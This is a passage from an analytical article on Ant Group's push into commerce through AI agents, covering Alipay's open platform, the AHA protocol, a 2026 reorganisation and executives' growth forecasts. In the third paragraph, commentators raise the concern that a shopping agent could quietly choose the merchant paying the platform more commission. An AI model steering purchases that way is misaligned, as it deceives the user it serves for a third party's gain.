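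Alipay's stronger motive is to protect the business it already has. People open the Alipay app to pay, and while they are there they also order food, book tickets and borrow money. If they ask an agent for these things instead, they have less reason to open Alipay, and the agent's maker may choose a different way to pay. If agents can't use Alipay, it could lose customers who never decided to leave. WeChat Pay is already testing its own card for agents.

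Observers disagree about what Alipay hopes to gain beyond that. The investor Guo Tao told 陈 that payment companies want to escape competition over fees by helping decide what to buy, which would let them learn more about users and have more influence. 李 of DoNews looked at the products announced in September and concluded that Ant wanted income from moving money, supplying AI models and running agents, rather than commissions for steering purchases. The products for sellers fit 李's description, since a meter for web searches doesn't influence which search engine an agent picks. Abao fits Guo's better, because it chooses a restaurant for the user, and a company in that position could charge restaurants for being chosen.

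李 raised this problem too. If two shops both have what the user wants, and the agent picks the one that charges more but pays the platform a higher commission, the user can't easily tell why. Wu Jia, who runs Alibaba's Qwen business, warned in August against letting agents' services turn into advertising. Advertising would be an easy way for Alipay to make money from agents, but it would probably make users trust them less.

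### The open platform and AHA

When Alipay announced its AI open platform in July, it predicted that agents would replace apps as the link between people and services. The platform is its attempt to remain part of that link even when users never open the Alipay app.

A merchant connects its service once, and Alipay's software adapts it to each device and AI app. Merchants can reuse their existing mini-programs. Alipay also offers to analyse which customers come back and to send coupons to those who don't. It expects merchants to compete less for high search rankings and more to be the service an agent calls.

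On phones, a protocol called Agent Hub Access (AHA) lets the phone's own assistant use Alipay's services across apps and devices. For example, someone watching a clip from a new film could ask the phone for a ticket. The assistant would pass the request to Alipay, whose agent would find the cinema and arrange the booking and payment. Alipay says the general protocols for connecting agents did not cover such purchases well. It presents AHA as part of an industry standard from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

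By August, Alipay had support from five phone brands and 16 carmakers, and its AHA partners included Huawei, OPPO, BYD and Qwen. This gives Alipay a way into devices it doesn't control. But the phone maker's assistant receives the request first and can route it elsewhere, so OPPO could send film ticket orders to Alipay today and to a competitor next year. Alipay is betting that its merchants, its payment system and its ability to check agents will make it the easiest choice.

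Small sellers gain less, because the platform opened to companies by invitation, and a phone's assistant is more likely to buy from a cinema than buy a two-fen industry report. If Alipay later opens the platform to individuals, a developer could reach users who have never heard of the developer's skill.

### The September reorganisation

On 21 September, Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, told staff in a memo that the company would merge its Alipay, digital payments and Zhima Credit (credit scoring) units into one Alipay Business Group. Wu Minzhi, who had spent more than two decades at Alibaba and headed its business-to-business arm, became president and remained Ant's head of personnel, according to Yicai Global's *Ant Restructures Alipay to Speed Up Agentic Commerce Layout* (2026).

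Before the merger, the open platform and agent payments belonged to different units with different heads, so a merchant that wanted both an agent to take orders and a way to charge for them had to deal with two parts of Ant. The merger should make it simpler for merchants to join, and credit scores might eventually help Alipay decide which buyers and sellers to trust with automatic payments.

Han wants every Alipay user to have an AI wallet and an assistant, and every merchant to find customers through the open platform. The memo emphasized merchants, on the theory that more services will create more demand from users. This is a sensible approach because the platform needs both groups to attract either one, and free orders had already shown that Alibaba could bring in users for a week. But recruiting merchants is slower and harder to achieve by spending money, because each merchant has to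 build a service and keep it running.

### Han's forecast

On 17 August, Han told Alipay's partners in Hangzhou that commerce through agents would see "explosive growth" within six to twelve months. Yicai Global's *Ant CEO Predicts ‘Explosive Growth’ in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports the argument that agents will become new intermediaries between buyers and sellers, match them better, and so serve many small needs that nobody bothers to serve now, enlarging the whole market. The two-fen report is a good example of such a need.

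Guo was more cautious in the same article, saying that merchants will quickly lose interest if they see no benefit, and that users need better services than they had before, not just a novel way to order. Guo also told Chen that the industry would grow gradually after the burst of activity at Spring Festival, and that risk controls, bookkeeping and after-sales service had to mature first. Wu Jia, whose app produced the burst, agreed that the business was still small and the models needed to improve.

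Han sounded less certain within a month of making the forecast. In a speech on 10 September, Han said the "ChatGPT moment" of agentic commerce had arrived. But 李 reported that Han also admitted at the event that the business had developed much more slowly in 2026 than people had expected at the end of 2025, and said online payment had taken perhaps 10 to 15 years to win general acceptance. On a panel with executives from Mastercard, OPPO and Alibaba, only Han had paid through an agent, buying about 40 yuan's worth of nuts and seaweed. When the panellists were asked the most they would let an agent spend in the coming year, Han gave the lowest figure, 200 yuan.

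Foreign companies have had similar disappointments. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a way to buy inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 and closed it the following March. Walmart found that shoppers there were about a third as likely to buy as those who clicked through to its own site. 李 also cites a June survey by the payment company Checkout.com, in which 89% of British and American merchants were preparing for purchases by agents, though these made up only 3% of transactions. Consumers may be more willing to use agents than these results suggest. In a survey by the Shanghai consumer council, 91% of 3,200 people were open to using them, though the council surveyed followers of its own social media account, and people who are open to using agents won't necessarily pay through them.

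Han's forecast covers mid-February to mid-August 2027. Chinese New Year falls on 6 February, so another round of free orders could easily produce a record week just before that period. The number of payments in an ordinary week in May would be a much better test, especially if Alipay reported sales through the receiving product separately from bubble tea orders.
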